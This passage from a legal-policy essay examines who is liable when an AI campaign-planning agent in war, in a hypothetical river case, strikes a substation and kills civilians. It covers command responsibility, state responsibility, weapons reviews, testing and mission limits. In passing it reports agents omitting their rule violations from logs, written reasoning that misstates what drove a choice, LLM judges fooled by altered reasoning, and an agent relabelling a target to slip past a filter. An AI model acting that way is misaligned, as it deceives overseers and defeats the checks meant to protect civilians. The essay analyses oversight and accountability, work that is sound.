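Buchan and Tsagourias list measures that a commander could take before a cyber weapon is used, including verifying that it works as expected, limiting where and how long it operates, giving it a list of protected targets and supervising it in real time. If it is about to commit a crime, the commander should change its code or deactivate it. If it is beyond reach inside an enemy network, the commander may have to warn the enemy that it is there. A commander need only take measures that are necessary and reasonable, which do not include checking every line of code.

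Miller defines "meaningful human control" in terms of similar duties. States and campaigners use this phrase for the human role they want in autonomous weapons, but the US government has objected that it is ambiguous and has preferred to ask whether machines help carry out commanders' intentions. Miller proposes that control is meaningful if it allows responsible command. Commanders do not have to approve each shot, but they must be able to understand what the weapon can do, limit at least the time and area in which it operates, and investigate when it does something unexpected.

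His main example is a weapon that hunts tanks and is slightly worse than a human at telling them from civilian vehicles. A commander could confine it to a stretch of road far from any town, at hours when few civilians drive there. If the enemy might jam communications, the commander could set it to stop attacking when it loses contact. These limits work because the commander knows what the weapon is looking for. But an agent confined to 72 hours and 50 kilometres could still have chosen the substation. A campaign agent would also need limits on the kinds of goal it may set, and each added limit would reduce the flexibility in planning that commanders want from it.

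Miller's model is also a better guide to what commanders ought to do than to when a court could convict them. A general who fell short of it might still be acquitted. The Bemba appeals judges accepted that a commander far from the crimes faces practical limits, and looked at what he could actually have done about the shortcomings the trial judges had found. A defence lawyer could point to similar limits for a commander who asked for a more restrictive agent and did not get one.

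The duty to punish seems to have no obvious target when the wrongdoer is software. Buchan and Tsagourias rely on the word "repress" in Article 28, which the Bemba trial judges defined with words such as "restrain" and "hold back". On that reading, a commander could repress an agent's crime by withdrawing the agent, having engineers repair it or reporting the strike. Spadaro objects that none of these measures deters, since an agent does not behave better because its predecessor was deleted. That is true, but repair may do more than punishment would to prevent the next strike, especially if every copy of the agent receives it.

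A change of command during the operation could leave another gap. Suppose a new officer takes over at hour 24, four hours after the strike. International courts have generally held that superiors are not liable for failing to punish crimes that subordinates committed before they took command. Buchan and Tsagourias think this is wrong, partly because the effects of a cyber attack may not be discovered until later. Even under the current rule, the new officer would have to act on the information in the logs. An officer who read them and left the agent running unchanged could be liable for the next strike, if the other elements were met.

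Prosecutors may also have to prove that the commander's failure led to the crime. The Čelebići trial judges did not require this, but Article 28 says the crime must be committed "as a result of" the failure. The judges in *Bemba* disagreed about what those words mean. Some asked whether the crimes would have happened if the commander had acted properly, while two of the appeals judges denied that any causal link was necessary. In the river case, this may be one of the easier elements to prove, because investigators could rerun the agent with electricity supplies removed from its list of permitted targets. But different runs can produce different plans, so a single rerun would prove little.

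### Someone else's crime or the commander's own failure?

Much of this disagreement depends on what command responsibility punishes. On one view, the commander shares liability for the subordinate's crime, so there must be a subordinate and a crime. Spadaro cites a leading commentary that calls this the prevailing view among scholars and judges. On the other view, the commander is guilty of neglecting a duty. Buchan and Tsagourias prefer this view and quote the Yugoslavia tribunal's *Halilović* judgment, which held that a commander is responsible for an omission and not "as though he had committed the crime himself".

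The neglect-of-duty view is easier to extend to software, since the commander's failure is the same whether an officer or an agent bombed the substation. But *Halilović* still concerned crimes by human subordinates. Coco suggests that the doctrine could become a separate offence of failing to take feasible measures against certain crimes, which would apply even when AI systems were involved, though he warns that this might take significant legal development. Mako's article mixes the two views. It says that command responsibility fails for autonomous weapons because the doctrine assumes human subordinates, but later calls it a key way to hold commanders liable for deploying weapons with serious, foreseeable defects. Both statements can be true only if the later one is about the commander's own decision to deploy.

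Strict liability would avoid these difficulties by making commanders guilty whenever their agents did something unlawful, whatever the commanders knew. Roff rejects it because it would "vitiate the entire doctrine", which depends on knowledge and control. Scharf and Bazzy also prefer to adapt existing rules. Coco thinks lawmakers could choose strict liability, but that reading it into current law would be a strained interpretation. Strict liability would also treat a commander who tested the agent for months the same as one who switched it on without reading the manual. Armies can already dismiss either commander without a criminal trial.

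The choice between the two views matters most for negligent commanders. A commander who read the alert and deliberately let the strike go ahead might be charged as a direct perpetrator, whether or not the agent counts as a subordinate. One who had tested the agent, restricted its goals and received no warning would be innocent on every view except strict liability. A negligent commander who left the alert unread for an hour could be guilty under Article 28 if a human officer had ordered the strike. Because an agent ordered it, Buchan and Tsagourias would still allow a conviction if the commander had effective control, while on Spadaro's and Coco's reading command responsibility would probably not apply.

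## If the commander is not liable, who is?

The worry that nobody might be responsible for what a machine does predates campaign agents. Matthias named it in *The responsibility gap* (2004), which discusses learning machines in general, from lifts to robot pets. He argued that we hold people responsible only for what they can control. Usually, this means the operator is responsible for the results if the machine behaves as its operating manual describes, and the manufacturer is responsible if it doesn't.

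Learning machines upset this arrangement. Matthias imagines a Mars rover that stores pictures of the ground it has crossed, records how difficult each stretch was, and uses this information to choose its route. One day it drives into a hole. The operator gave no command that sent it there, and the programmer can say that the algorithm was sound and that the rover relied on what it had learned on Mars. Matthias concludes that neither had enough control to be responsible. In his view, society can either give up such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or accept that nobody is responsible for some of what they do. A campaign agent's memory of earlier strikes creates the same difficulty, even if nobody retrains its model during the war.

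Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applied the problem to war. In his example, an AI-controlled aircraft deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons, perhaps because guarding prisoners would be too great a burden. Sparrow asks whether the programmers, the commanding officer or the machine should stand trial, and finds none of these answers satisfactory. He argues that the more a machine acts on its own ends, the less anyone else is to blame, yet it is hard to see how we could hold the machine responsible. He thinks a just war requires that someone can be held responsible for each death, because enemies deserve that much respect and their relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why. Accidents sometimes leave nobody to blame, but he considers it unethical to use a weapon that typically does so.

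Sparrow's argument depends on the machine having ends of its own. The river agent chose to stop the trains, but it did so to achieve the commander's aim. By Sparrow's definition, an agent is not autonomous if other people's ends determine its actions, so the commander who supplied the aim could still be to blame.

Schieman, in *The Soldier's Share*, denies that there is a gap. He regards autonomous weapons as sophisticated tools and holds the people who delegate tasks to them responsible. His main example is Steven Green, an American soldier who murdered an Iraqi family after telling an army mental-health team four times that he wanted to kill Iraqis. Schieman blames both Green and the leaders who kept him on duty. He expects autonomous weapons to strengthen such duties to foresee harm, so more people may share the blame.

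This answer works well when there were warning signs, as there were with Green, but it is weaker when an agent has passed its tests and then does something new. It also concerns moral blame, for which courts do not always convict. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, suggest that a person of high standing could accept responsibility in advance for whatever an autonomous weapon does. A minister could promise to resign if it did something wrong, but a criminal court would still need proof of what the minister did and knew.

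### The person who launched the agent

Even if command responsibility fails because software is not a subordinate, a prosecutor could charge the commander with carrying out the attack. For war crimes of this kind, the criminal act is directing, launching or making an attack. Gaeta (2024), in *Who Acts When Autonomous Weapons Strike?*, argues that the user of a weapon with AI targeting always performs that act, even if an algorithm picks the target or the weapon malfunctions. Her argument extends most easily to campaign agents where the crime is "directing" an attack, because that word seems to her to cover the whole decision-making process. "Launching" and "making" seem limited to the violence itself, which the commander did not order at hour 20.

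A guilty mind is harder to establish. As Justice in Conflict points out, a commander or programmer who helps cause an attack is not criminally responsible without intent, knowledge or recklessness. Article 30 of the Rome Statute normally requires "intent and knowledge". People intend a consequence if they mean to cause it or are aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". Knowledge also includes awareness of a circumstance, such as a target being civilian.

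Recklessness means taking an unjustified risk while foreseeing that it may cause harm. It usually falls short of Article 30 because a commander who thinks an agent *may* hit civilians is not aware that it *will*. Many scholars read the article this way, according to *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a study by Bo, Bruun and Boulanin (2022) for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. Lawyers still dispute whether the court could apply *dolus eventualis*, a concept in continental European law that covers people who foresee a likely harm and accept it.

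Additional Protocol I instead requires that the attacker acted "wilfully". The ICRC's commentary says the word covers recklessness but not ordinary negligence, and the Yugoslavia tribunal took the same view. That tribunal has closed, so its reading now matters mainly to national courts. The table applies these standards to the crime of attacking civilians.

| The commander's state of mind | International Criminal Court | Protocol I, as the ICRC reads it | National law |
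|---|---|---|---|
| Wants the agent to hit civilians | Guilty | Guilty | Guilty |
| Is practically certain that it will | Guilty | Guilty | Guilty |
| Sees a serious risk and takes it | Probably not guilty, but disputed | Guilty | Guilty in some states |
| Carelessly fails to see the risk | Not guilty | Not guilty | A crime in some states, a disciplinary matter in others |
| Could not have foreseen it | Not guilty | Not guilty | Normally not guilty |

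Campaign agents make it harder to separate risk from certainty because they may order so many strikes. Suppose an agent wrongly treats civilians as a lawful target in one strike out of 20, and its errors are independent. The chance of at least one error is about 26 per cent over six strikes and more than 99 per cent over 100. A commander who knew this and used the agent anyway for 100 strikes would be practically certain that it would attack civilians, but would not know in which strike. A court that tied intent to a specific attack would probably acquit the commander.

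In the river case, suppose again that the trains carry only evacuees and that the strike on the substation kills 22 civilians. A commander who had never heard of the substation would lack the intent and knowledge that Article 30 requires. The prosecutor might not be able to rely on Protocol I either, because the agent aimed at an object and not at people. The Protocol's related crime of launching an indiscriminate attack requires knowledge that the attack will cause excessive civilian losses. The prosecutor would probably need a national offence of attacking civilian objects for which recklessness is enough.

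If the agent had bombed the evacuation trains themselves, and the commander knew that it had chosen civilian targets in an exercise, a national court that accepted recklessness might convict the commander, though the International Criminal Court probably could not. Gaeta suggests that a person who reuses a weapon after unintended strikes could even have intent. That seems right only if the earlier failures made another one close to certain.

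Even a commander who read the agent's alert about the evacuees and did nothing may be hard to convict. Bo and colleagues say it is unsettled whether failing to stop an attack counts as committing the crime. The drafters of the Rome Statute could not agree on a general rule about omissions, so they left it out. Failing to take precautions is not in itself a war crime, though a court may treat it as evidence of intent. The question of omission would not arise if the agent needed an officer's approval and the officer gave it knowing about the evacuees.

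### Developers, trainers and officials

Engineers decide much of what an agent can do, so Bo and colleagues ask whether an engineer could be guilty of assisting a war crime. A person can aid a crime from far away under Article 25(3)(c) of the Rome Statute, including by providing the means to commit it.

One obstacle to prosecuting programmers is that a war crime must be connected with an armed conflict, and they usually do their work in peacetime. This may protect developers of campaign agents less often than it protected earlier weapons engineers, because a company could well be updating an agent's model in the middle of a war, given the Pentagon's hurry to adopt new commercial models. Military staff might also change the agent's settings between strikes.

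Remoteness is harder to overcome. Many teams contribute to a system, sometimes years apart and for different purposes, and commanders may later adjust it. A prosecutor would have to find the person whose work had a substantial effect on the crime. With a language model, that might mean showing that one choice of training data led to the substation strike, which even the developers might be unable to do.

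The prosecutor would also have to prove that the developer knew about the conflict and knew that the work would assist a crime. The Rome Statute also requires that the help be given "for the purpose of facilitating" the crime. Lawyers disagree about how much this adds to the knowledge requirement, but a developer who wants the agent to pass its tests and sell well does not obviously have that purpose. There must also be a crime to assist, and if the commander is innocent and software cannot commit crimes, it is hard to see whose crime the developer assisted.

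Bo is more optimistic in other work. As Gaeta describes it, Bo argues that programmers keep significant control over a weapon after its release because they partly decide how it follows the law. They could therefore be responsible if they could foresee the risk of a crime. This argument would apply to an engineer who knew that the agent ignored reports of civilians when those reports got in the way of its goal, and who hid the test results, but not to one who trained a general-purpose model that the army later connected to its targeting system.

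Gaeta raises the possibility that officials could be criminally liable under Article 36 of Protocol I, an idea she says nobody has yet explored. The article obliges states to determine whether the use of a new weapon would be unlawful. If that duty also bound the individuals involved in developing or buying a weapon, a serious failure to carry it out might be a crime. But the article is addressed to states, so a court would have to go well beyond its text to convict an official under it.

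In the river case, the most plausible defendant would be a technician attached to the headquarters who had removed electricity supplies from the agent's list of forbidden targets the day before. The technician acted during the war, and there would be a record of the change. The prosecution would still fail if the technician only wanted to give the agent more options. The people who trained the model months earlier would almost certainly escape liability.

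### The state that used it

A state can be responsible for breaking the law even if no individual is guilty. The International Law Commission, a UN body that drafts and codifies international law, set out the general rules in 2001. A state is responsible for an act that is attributable to it and breaches one of its international obligations. The conduct of its armed forces is attributable to the state.

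Some lawyers doubt that this works for autonomous systems. Gaeta discusses a study by Berenice Boutin, who looks for a causal link between human conduct and the breach. Boutin finds one when an operator controls the weapon or can override it. She also finds one when software only advises, because leaders chose to rely on it. But when nobody can intervene after launch, she considers the link too weak and proposes treating the system as if it acted under the state's direction and control.

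Gaeta has two replies. The first is that if a leader's decision to use advisory software is a sufficient link, so is the decision to use a weapon that nobody can stop. The second, more fundamental reply is that attribution does not require causation. Roberto Ago, whose reports shaped the Commission's rules, wrote that attribution has "nothing to do with a link of natural causality". It requires instead that the people who deployed the system were performing a function of the state. Article 91 of Protocol I likewise makes a party to a conflict responsible for all acts by members of its armed forces. Gaeta warns that any other rule would let states blame unlawful attacks on software that nobody can explain.

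Her argument is persuasive and extends easily to campaign agents. The commander who gave the 72-hour order was performing a function of the state, even though the agent chose the substation.

Pacholska (2022), in *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction*, agrees that military AI raises no unique issue under the law of state responsibility. She thinks the gap is in the law of war, which is unclear about honest mistakes. In her example, villagers carrying machetes flee from an armed group towards a military base at night, and the base's automated defences identify them as a threat. If the commander has sentries check and they wrongly confirm the threat, Pacholska thinks attacking the villagers may breach no rule, as long as no other precaution was feasible. If the system fires without that check, the state has breached the principles of distinction and precaution,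 and it is responsible because its commander chose to use the system.

Gaeta disagrees about honest mistakes and argues that a reasonable error does not excuse a breach of the ban on attacking civilians. Pacholska relies on a 2005 decision of the Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission, a UK court ruling and the positions of several states, but admits that this support is modest.

In the river case, the state would be responsible on either view if a check of the substation was feasible. No person verified it, and omitting a feasible check would breach the state's duty to take precautions even if the agent honestly mistook evacuees for troops, as far as software can do that. The state might plead *force majeure*, which excuses conduct forced on a state by an irresistible or unforeseen event. Gaeta doubts that a state could easily meet the plea's strict conditions, and meeting them would be especially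 hard for a state that had chosen an agent because it could change its own plans.

Pacholska worries that relying on a commander's wrongful conduct could be unfair to them, for example if the system had passed its legal review and had worked in similar conditions before. For future systems that can change their own rules, she suggests treating the machine as an agent of the state, so that responsibility need not depend on the commander's conduct. She calls this a proposal for new law. It may be unnecessary if Gaeta is right that the force's attack already counts as the state's act.

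### What reparation can do that a trial cannot

State responsibility covers organisational failures. If planners wrote a vague order, testers missed a fault and nobody was assigned to read the alerts, there may be no guilty individual, but the state can still owe compensation. The money could rebuild the substation and support the families of the 22 dead, who might get nothing from a trial that ended in an acquittal.

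Human Rights Watch (2015) argues that criminal punishment may deter the offender and others, gives victims the satisfaction of seeing a guilty person condemned, and helps to avoid blaming a whole group. Reparation does little of this, because taxpayers bear the cost and the officer who ignored the alert may be promoted. Reparation could still meet part of Sparrow's demand if the state had to explain why the patients died, but it would not identify a person responsible for their deaths.

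Reparation is also hard to obtain. Crootof (2022) writes in *War Torts* that international law gives civilians harmed in war no individual remedy. Their government can claim on their behalf, but it may be weak, defeated or unwilling. Pacholska notes that states often make voluntary payments without admitting responsibility, even after obvious violations. Very few bodies have had the power to decide such claims, which is why the Eritrea-Ethiopia commission's rulings attract so much attention.

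### Proposals for new liability

A tort is a civil wrong for which the wrongdoer owes compensation instead of facing punishment. In an earlier article, also called *War Torts*, Crootof (2016) argues that autonomous weapons may sink a cruise ship or destroy a village without anyone acting intentionally or recklessly. She thinks nobody can or should be criminally liable in such cases. Tort law, by contrast, exists to deal with unintended harm. Crootof points out that the Industrial Revolution helped produce modern tort law, and suggests autonomous weapons might lead to international "war torts".

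Her later article extends the idea beyond autonomous weapons. States owe reparation only for unlawful acts, so nobody is liable for unintended harm from a lawful attack. She proposes an international regime to fill this gap. Under this regime, the families in the river case could claim even if the substation had been a lawful target and the expected deaths had not been excessive. They would not need to prove what anyone knew. A state that expected to pay would also have a reason to choose a safer agent.

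However, a rich state might treat the payments as a cost of using agents and keep using them. States would also have to agree to the regime, and those that expected to pay the most would have the least reason to join. War torts would therefore do much more to compensate victims than to assign blame.

In November 2026 Castellanos-Jankiewicz called for rules that "reach beyond individual human intent". He wants enforceable obligations for states that use unpredictable weapons, and liability for the companies that build them. He writes that the operators of the drone that killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia "selected a target category, not a victim". The river commander's order did not even name a target category.

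If Gaeta is right, states already have the obligations he wants but lack a forum that can enforce them. Company liability would be a larger change. He complains that the text government experts prepared for that month's UN meeting assigned no responsibility to technology companies. Making them pay could encourage better testing and honest warnings about what an agent cannot do. But a company that sold a planning tool with clear limits could fairly complain if it had to pay after an army removed those limits. Much would depend on whether the law made companies liable only for defects or for any harm their products caused.

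### What would the logs prove?

Each route needs different evidence. Britain has told the UN that automatic recording might improve accountability. An agent's log might show when it read the report of evacuees, when it set the railway goal and which officer opened the alert. That would be a fuller record than a human staff usually leaves.

| Route | What someone would have to prove about the substation | What a log might show | Likely result |
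|---|---|---|---|
| Trial of the commander as the attacker | The commander knew it was a civilian object | Whether the commander opened the alert | Fails if the alert went unread, and uncertain if the commander read it and did nothing |
| Trial of a developer | The developer meant to help a crime | Who changed a setting, and when | Almost certainly fails |
| State responsibility | The armed forces breached the law of war | That no person verified the target | Succeeds in law, if a check was feasible and a forum can hear the claim |
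| War tort | The strike caused the deaths | The times of the strike and the power cut | Would succeed if states created the regime |

Even a complete log may not show why the agent acted. An agent built on a language model may write down reasons, but these do not reliably reflect what produced its choice, and the agents in *Unfinished-Bench* often left out their violations.

This matters less for state responsibility than for the other existing routes. A court could find that nobody had verified the substation even if it did not know why the agent chose it. A developer's trial might depend on whether the cause was a design defect, bad data or the commander's order. A trial of the commander requires evidence of the commander's state of mind, which the agent's reasoning cannot supply. A log can show that the alert was open for 40 seconds, but not whether the commander understood it.

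Castellanos-Jankiewicz points out that when jamming cuts a drone's link, it can be impossible to establish what the drone saw or targeted, even afterwards. An agent at headquarters might keep a full record of its plan while the weapons it sent out leave no record of what they saw or targeted.

Bo and colleagues recommend paying more attention to administrative and safety investigations, which can begin without a suspected war crime and look for faults across an organisation. These could find that nobody had the job of reading the agent's alerts. But armed forces usually investigate themselves, and outside investigators depend on the state's willingness to share evidence unless a binding UN Security Council decision gives them authority. In the river case, the state most likely to be responsible would also control the logs.

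## Could legal review, testing and limits on the mission make such a system lawful to use?

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I applies before a system reaches the battlefield, unlike trials and compensation, which follow harm. A state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare must determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". The state can then reject the system or accept it on conditions.

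Many states seem to neglect this duty. More than 170 have joined the Protocol, but observers know of fewer than 20 countries that review new weapons, according to *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* (Buchan, 2026). The United States and Israel never joined, but both review weapons as a matter of policy. The United States denies that customary law requires these reviews.

### Does the duty cover planning software?

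Planning software is hardly a weapon, since it injures nobody by itself, but Buchan would count much of it as a "means" of warfare. That term covers equipment that is not a weapon but directly affects a force's ability to attack, including decision-support software that informs targeting. He includes Israel's Lavender and Gospel, its counterpart for military buildings, even though people made the final decisions. He would exclude software that maps terrain or helps a pilot navigate. An agent that put the substation on a target list would therefore need a review, but one that only scheduled fuel deliveries probably would not.

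American policy is narrower and requires reviews only of weapons and weapon systems. Software counts as part of a weapon system if it is integral to that system. Buchan thinks Israel's Iron Dome air defence qualifies as a whole, since nothing interrupts the chain from identifying a rocket to intercepting it. By the same reasoning, a campaign agent that sent targets straight to uncrewed aircraft would be part of a weapon system, but the same agent might not need an American weapons review if an officer had to approve each target.

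Some lawyers would avoid this dispute over definitions. A blog post published by the ICRC (2022) argues for reviewing all "technologies of warfare", because software can change a force's capabilities as much as a weapon can. The Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Military Artificial Intelligence Capabilities* (2025) recommends asking whether international law regulates anything the system does and, if so, whether the system can comply.

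Goussac and Liivoja (2026), in *Legal Reviews of Military AI*, find a second legal basis for reviews in Common Article 1 of the Geneva Conventions, which obliges states to respect IHL and ensure respect for it. This obligation is not limited to weapons or to the period before a system enters service. Buchan agrees that the article requires a review, but thinks it demands less than Article 36, which applies from the first study of a system and covers all of international law. For a campaign agent, the timing matters more than the inclusion of systems other than weapons, because the agent forms most of its goals after it enters service.

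### What can a reviewer establish in advance?

A reviewer assesses a system's normal or expected use, not every possible misuse. Buchan gives the example of an uncrewed vehicle with a machine gun. In tests, it distinguishes combatants from civilians well at low speed, on stable ground and in good weather, but much less well at high speed, on rough ground and in bad weather. The reviewer can turn these results into a checklist for commanders, which works because they can check the ground and the forecast before sending the vehicle out.

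A reviewer could learn some similar things about the river agent, such as whether it obeys a no-strike list, whether it stops when told to, and how often it mistakes passenger trains for troop trains. But nobody could know in advance whether the substation would be a military objective at hour 20.

Buchan accepts that distinction, proportionality and precautions depend on the circumstances, which commanders usually judge best. He says that if a new system makes those judgements harder, the reviewer should attach conditions to its use. This assumes that a commander will still make the judgements. If the agent makes them, the reviewer has to decide whether software can be trusted with them across a whole campaign, and its reliability in that role is far harder to show than accuracy on rough ground.

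He suggests strict conditions for AI systems that technical experts cannot show to be explainable, predictable and secure. Reviewers might limit them to defence or stable environments, or require direct human control at all times. If such measures were impossible or inadequate, the reviewer could find that the system had no lawful use. Taken literally, these conditions would rule out most campaign agents built on language models, since armed forces want them to work in unstable environments and without constant human control.

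Buchan thinks a material change to a system requires a new review, for example if engineers modify software that defends a state's own networks so that it pursues attackers into their networks. Making a drone lighter to save fuel would not require one. Australia intends to review autonomous weapons throughout their service life, but Buchan does not think Article 36 requires this. At hour 20 the river agent has started to attack a new kind of object, but nobody has modified it, so his test would not require a new review. A commander and a legal adviser could in principle carry out a review in the field, but Buchan doubts they would have the technical knowledge to review AI.

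Actual modifications may also come too fast for legal review. The Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge* describes a conflict between the duty to review changes and the need to modify autonomous weapons quickly when the enemy learns to deceive them. The Pentagon's 30-day target for fielding new commercial models would add to the pressure.

Goussac and Liivoja call legal reviews essential but insufficient. One reason is that much of the necessary information belongs to the companies that build the systems. Another is that a national review applies the law as the reviewing state understands it and cannot settle how much human involvement the law requires. Two competent reviewers could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same agent if only one accepted the ICRC's view of human judgement.

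### Why do passed tests reveal little about future plans?

Legal reviewers rely on test results. To assess the value of such results for AI agents, Richard and colleagues collected 240 testing practices from 26 documents, mostly American, British and NATO, and interviewed about a dozen experts. They consider a system more of an agent the more it works without direct human intervention, responds to changes around it, takes the initiative towards an objective without being told how to reach it, and communicates and shares out tasks. From this they derive seven properties that testing must address.

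| Property | What it could mean at the river |
|---|---|
| Persistent memory | By hour 20 the agent relies on conclusions it had not reached when testers examined it |
| Objective flexibility | It turns from bridges to trains |
| Expanding integration | Staff connect it to a railway database after its approval |
| Open-ended action space | It devises a strike that no designer had listed |
| Proactive information seeking | It looks up train movements but not the hospital's power supply |
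| Accumulated variation | Another run ends with a strike on the railway junction |
| Delegation among agents | One agent identifies trains as the problem and another picks the substation, without knowing why the first wanted the trains stopped |

Testers cannot try every possible behaviour, so they divide behaviours into classes and sample from each. Richard and colleagues describe how this can fail. In their example, an agent proposes moving a maintenance unit between two support areas, and also moving the unit that screens the main attack, an hour before the attack begins. Both are "unit reassignments", so a tester who checks only the first may approve a system capable of the second. A tester at the river might put bridges and substations into one class called "fixed infrastructure", test several bridges, and never discover what the agent does about hospitals.

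Even a perfect test score gives only limited assurance that an agent will follow the rules. Suppose an agent completes 300 test scenarios without breaking a rule. If those scenarios were a random sample of what it would meet in war, testers could be 95 per cent confident that it fails less than 1 per cent of the time. But if failures were independent, an agent that failed 1 per cent of the time would have a 96 per cent chance of failing at least once in the 312 revisions of the river plan. The scenarios also would not be a random sample, because the agent's own earlier choices create many of the situations it later faces.

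Richard and colleagues locate the weakness in the step from evidence to conclusion. The test results may be sound and the safety requirement clear, yet the results may not support the claim that the agent will behave the same way in the field. They therefore recommend making narrower claims that evidence can support:

- Testers should approve an agent for a defined role and set of conditions, as makers of self-driving cars define the roads, speeds and weather their cars can handle. This is harder in war because the enemy will try to push the agent outside those conditions.
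- They should examine every step the agent takes, since an acceptable final answer can hide an unsafe route to it.
- They should run the agent repeatedly from the same starting point to measure how much its plans vary.
- Separate software should check high-consequence actions against fixed rules before the agent can carry them out.
- Armed forces should keep monitoring the agent in service, give test evidence an expiry date, and name someone responsible for the remaining uncertainty.
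- They should test a group of agents again when its members change. In one experiment that Richard and colleagues cite, two models each gave in to less than 3 per cent of attacks when attacked separately, but an attacker who combined them obtained unsafe output 43 per cent of the time.

Engineers might help explain the change at hour 20 by keeping a frozen copy of the approved version of the agent and feeding it some of the same reports. If the copy also switched to the railway, the new reports would probably explain the change. If it kept choosing bridges across many runs, the cause might lie in what the fielded agent had stored in memory. This would give an officer a reason to look more closely, but it would not establish whether the substation was a lawful target.

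Many of these methods are recent, and nobody has validated them in military command. Using a language model to judge an agent's steps is a particular concern. It would save a great deal of labour, but Richard and colleagues cite research in which altering an agent's written reasoning without changing its actions raised the judge's false-positive rate by up to 90 per cent. They recommend using such judges to explore problems, not to certify systems.

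### Corn's case for moving responsibility to procurement

If the agent's behaviour depends mainly on how people built and tested it, the officials who approve it may matter more to the law than the officers who use it. Corn (2016) argues for this in *Autonomous weapons systems* by comparing the weapon with a soldier. Soldiers also act on their own judgement, and no army can guarantee that they will obey the law. Armies trust them because basic training prepares them and their commanders keep shaping their conduct through further training, example and discipline.

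An autonomous weapon gets only the first part of this preparation. Corn likens it to a replacement soldier sent into battle straight from basic training, except that a new soldier quickly picks up the unit's standards. The field commander must "essentially take on faith" that the weapon will follow the law. Corn concludes that the decisive point for compliance moves from training and command to development and procurement.

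Corn wants three safeguards at that stage. The force must define precisely what the weapon is for and how it may be used. The state must set compliance standards and refuse to field any weapon that fails them. Lawyers who understand the technology must then review the weapon. He would demand more confidence in the weapon than in a soldier, partly because field commanders cannot correct it later and partly because engineers can examine software more thoroughly than anyone can examine a person's mind. He cites Robert Bales, an American sergeant who massacred civilians in Kandahar, as an example of a soldier with a hidden flaw.

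Corn's comparison with software is weaker now, because he expected experts to be able to "debug" a weapon's artificial intelligence to a high degree of certainty, and researchers still cannot fully explain what a language model does. His stricter standard is therefore harder to meet, but no less reasonable. His first safeguard is also hard to apply to a campaign agent. His examples of a weapon's purpose are narrow, such as finding and suppressing enemy air defences, whereas a purpose as broad as "plan and run the campaign" would give a lawyer very little to review.

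Corn proposes "procurement responsibility" to make officials take approval seriously. The official who approved a weapon would be criminally liable for a violation if the approval process had been objectively inadequate to ensure compliance. He concedes that the existing doctrine of command responsibility cannot support this, because procurement officials rarely command anyone. Lawmakers would have to extend the doctrine or create a new offence.

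In the river example, this would hold an official responsible for ignoring tests in which the agent dismissed reports of civilians. It would be unfair to blame the official if the agent had passed demanding tests of bridge attacks and a commander then gave it an order with no limits on targets. A field commander has more influence over a campaign agent than over the weapons Corn describes, because the commander writes the order that the agent interprets. It would make more sense to hold the official responsible for establishing what the agent can safely do and the commander for keeping orders within those limits.

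### Which limit would have stopped the agent at hour 20?

Limits on use can make a weapon acceptable even if it cannot tell a civilian from a combatant. Corn compares two such weapons, anti-personnel mines and Phalanx, the automatic gun that defends American warships against missiles. Many states have banned the mines, but Phalanx has caused no similar outcry because almost nothing except an incoming missile would set it off at sea.

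Deveraux (2026) develops this approach for autonomous weapons in *A Human-Centric Framework*, a study published by the US Army War College. Like Ekelhof, he thinks the debate focuses too much on the last moments before a strike. In his view, people control these weapons by designing them, giving them missions, and deciding when and where to use them. The Pentagon's directive on autonomy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", but he complains that it never explains what a commander must do to meet that standard.

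Deveraux proposes four requirements. Operators would need training and a formal certificate. The policy would specify which commanders could release which weapons, with senior headquarters controlling weapons sent deep into enemy territory. Staff would set restrictions for each mission, using a checklist that covers the area, the flight paths, the types of target and the time a weapon may operate without human contact. Commanders would have to report and investigate unintended attacks, and a database would record these mishaps, like the one used for aviation safety. If a trained staff had planned a lawful attack this way, he would consider the requirement of human judgement met.

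His framework concerns weapons that carry out a plan, so it applies to a campaign agent only if people have set real limits on what the agent may plan. The table shows how several possible limits would work in the river example, assuming the substation is 30 kilometres from the river.

| Limit in the commander's order | Would it have stopped the substation strike? |
|---|---|
| Attack only within 50 kilometres of the river | No |
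| Stop after 72 hours | No, since the strike comes soon after hour 20 |
| Contact a human at least every six hours | Only if a contact fell between the new goal and the strike, and the agent mentioned the goal |
| Drop no bombs within a kilometre of the hospital | No, if the substation is further away |
| Attack only bridges, ferries and military vehicles | Yes, because a substation is none of these |
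| Ask before adopting any new intermediate goal | Yes, when the agent first turned to the railway, if it recognised that as a new goal |

A cap on expected civilian deaths might also have stopped the strike, but only if the agent had counted the hospital patients.

The last row of the table resembles a rule that already applies to American autonomous weapons. As Deveraux explains the Pentagon's directive, a weapon that cannot complete its mission within its limits may not change the mission or continue under a broader intent. It must get new guidance from a human operator, and if it cannot get any, it must return to base or destroy itself.

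Whether this rule would have required the agent to ask before the change at hour 20 depends on how broadly the order defined the mission. If the mission was to destroy two bridges, attacking the railway was a new mission and the agent had to ask. If it was to keep the reserves from crossing, attacking the railway was only another way to carry it out. A campaign agent receives the second kind of order almost by definition, so the rule would rarely restrain it unless commanders also listed the intermediate goals they had approved.

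The list of target types is probably the more reliable safeguard. Deciding whether a goal is new requires interpretation, and the agent might treat stopping trains as part of what it was already doing. It is simpler to check whether an object is of a permitted type, and ordinary software could block a command to strike anything else. The classification would have to come from a map or database that people maintain, because an agent that could supply its own label might call the substation "railway equipment" and strike it.

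### Writing down decisions in advance

Commanders could make such limits more flexible by deciding beforehand what the agent should do if circumstances change. Devitt's chapter *Meaningful Human Command* models its advance control directives on the documents in which patients record what treatment they want if they become unable to decide. Devitt argues that training can speed up instinctive responses but not careful deliberation, so people should deliberate before the mission, with experts and without time pressure.

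They would prepare by working with the system in trials and simulations. Engineers would slow down a fast cyber operation so people could examine each decision, and speed up a long undersea patrol so people could stay attentive. For a swarm, engineers could run many simulations quickly and show people the range of results.

In the river example, the staff might rehearse the operation hundreds of times in the week before. If the agent targeted the railway in some rehearsals, the commander could write, "If reserves move by rail, you may attack track outside towns. Do not attack electricity supplies without asking." The agent could then respond to the trains at once, acting on a decision the commander had made with the hospital in mind.

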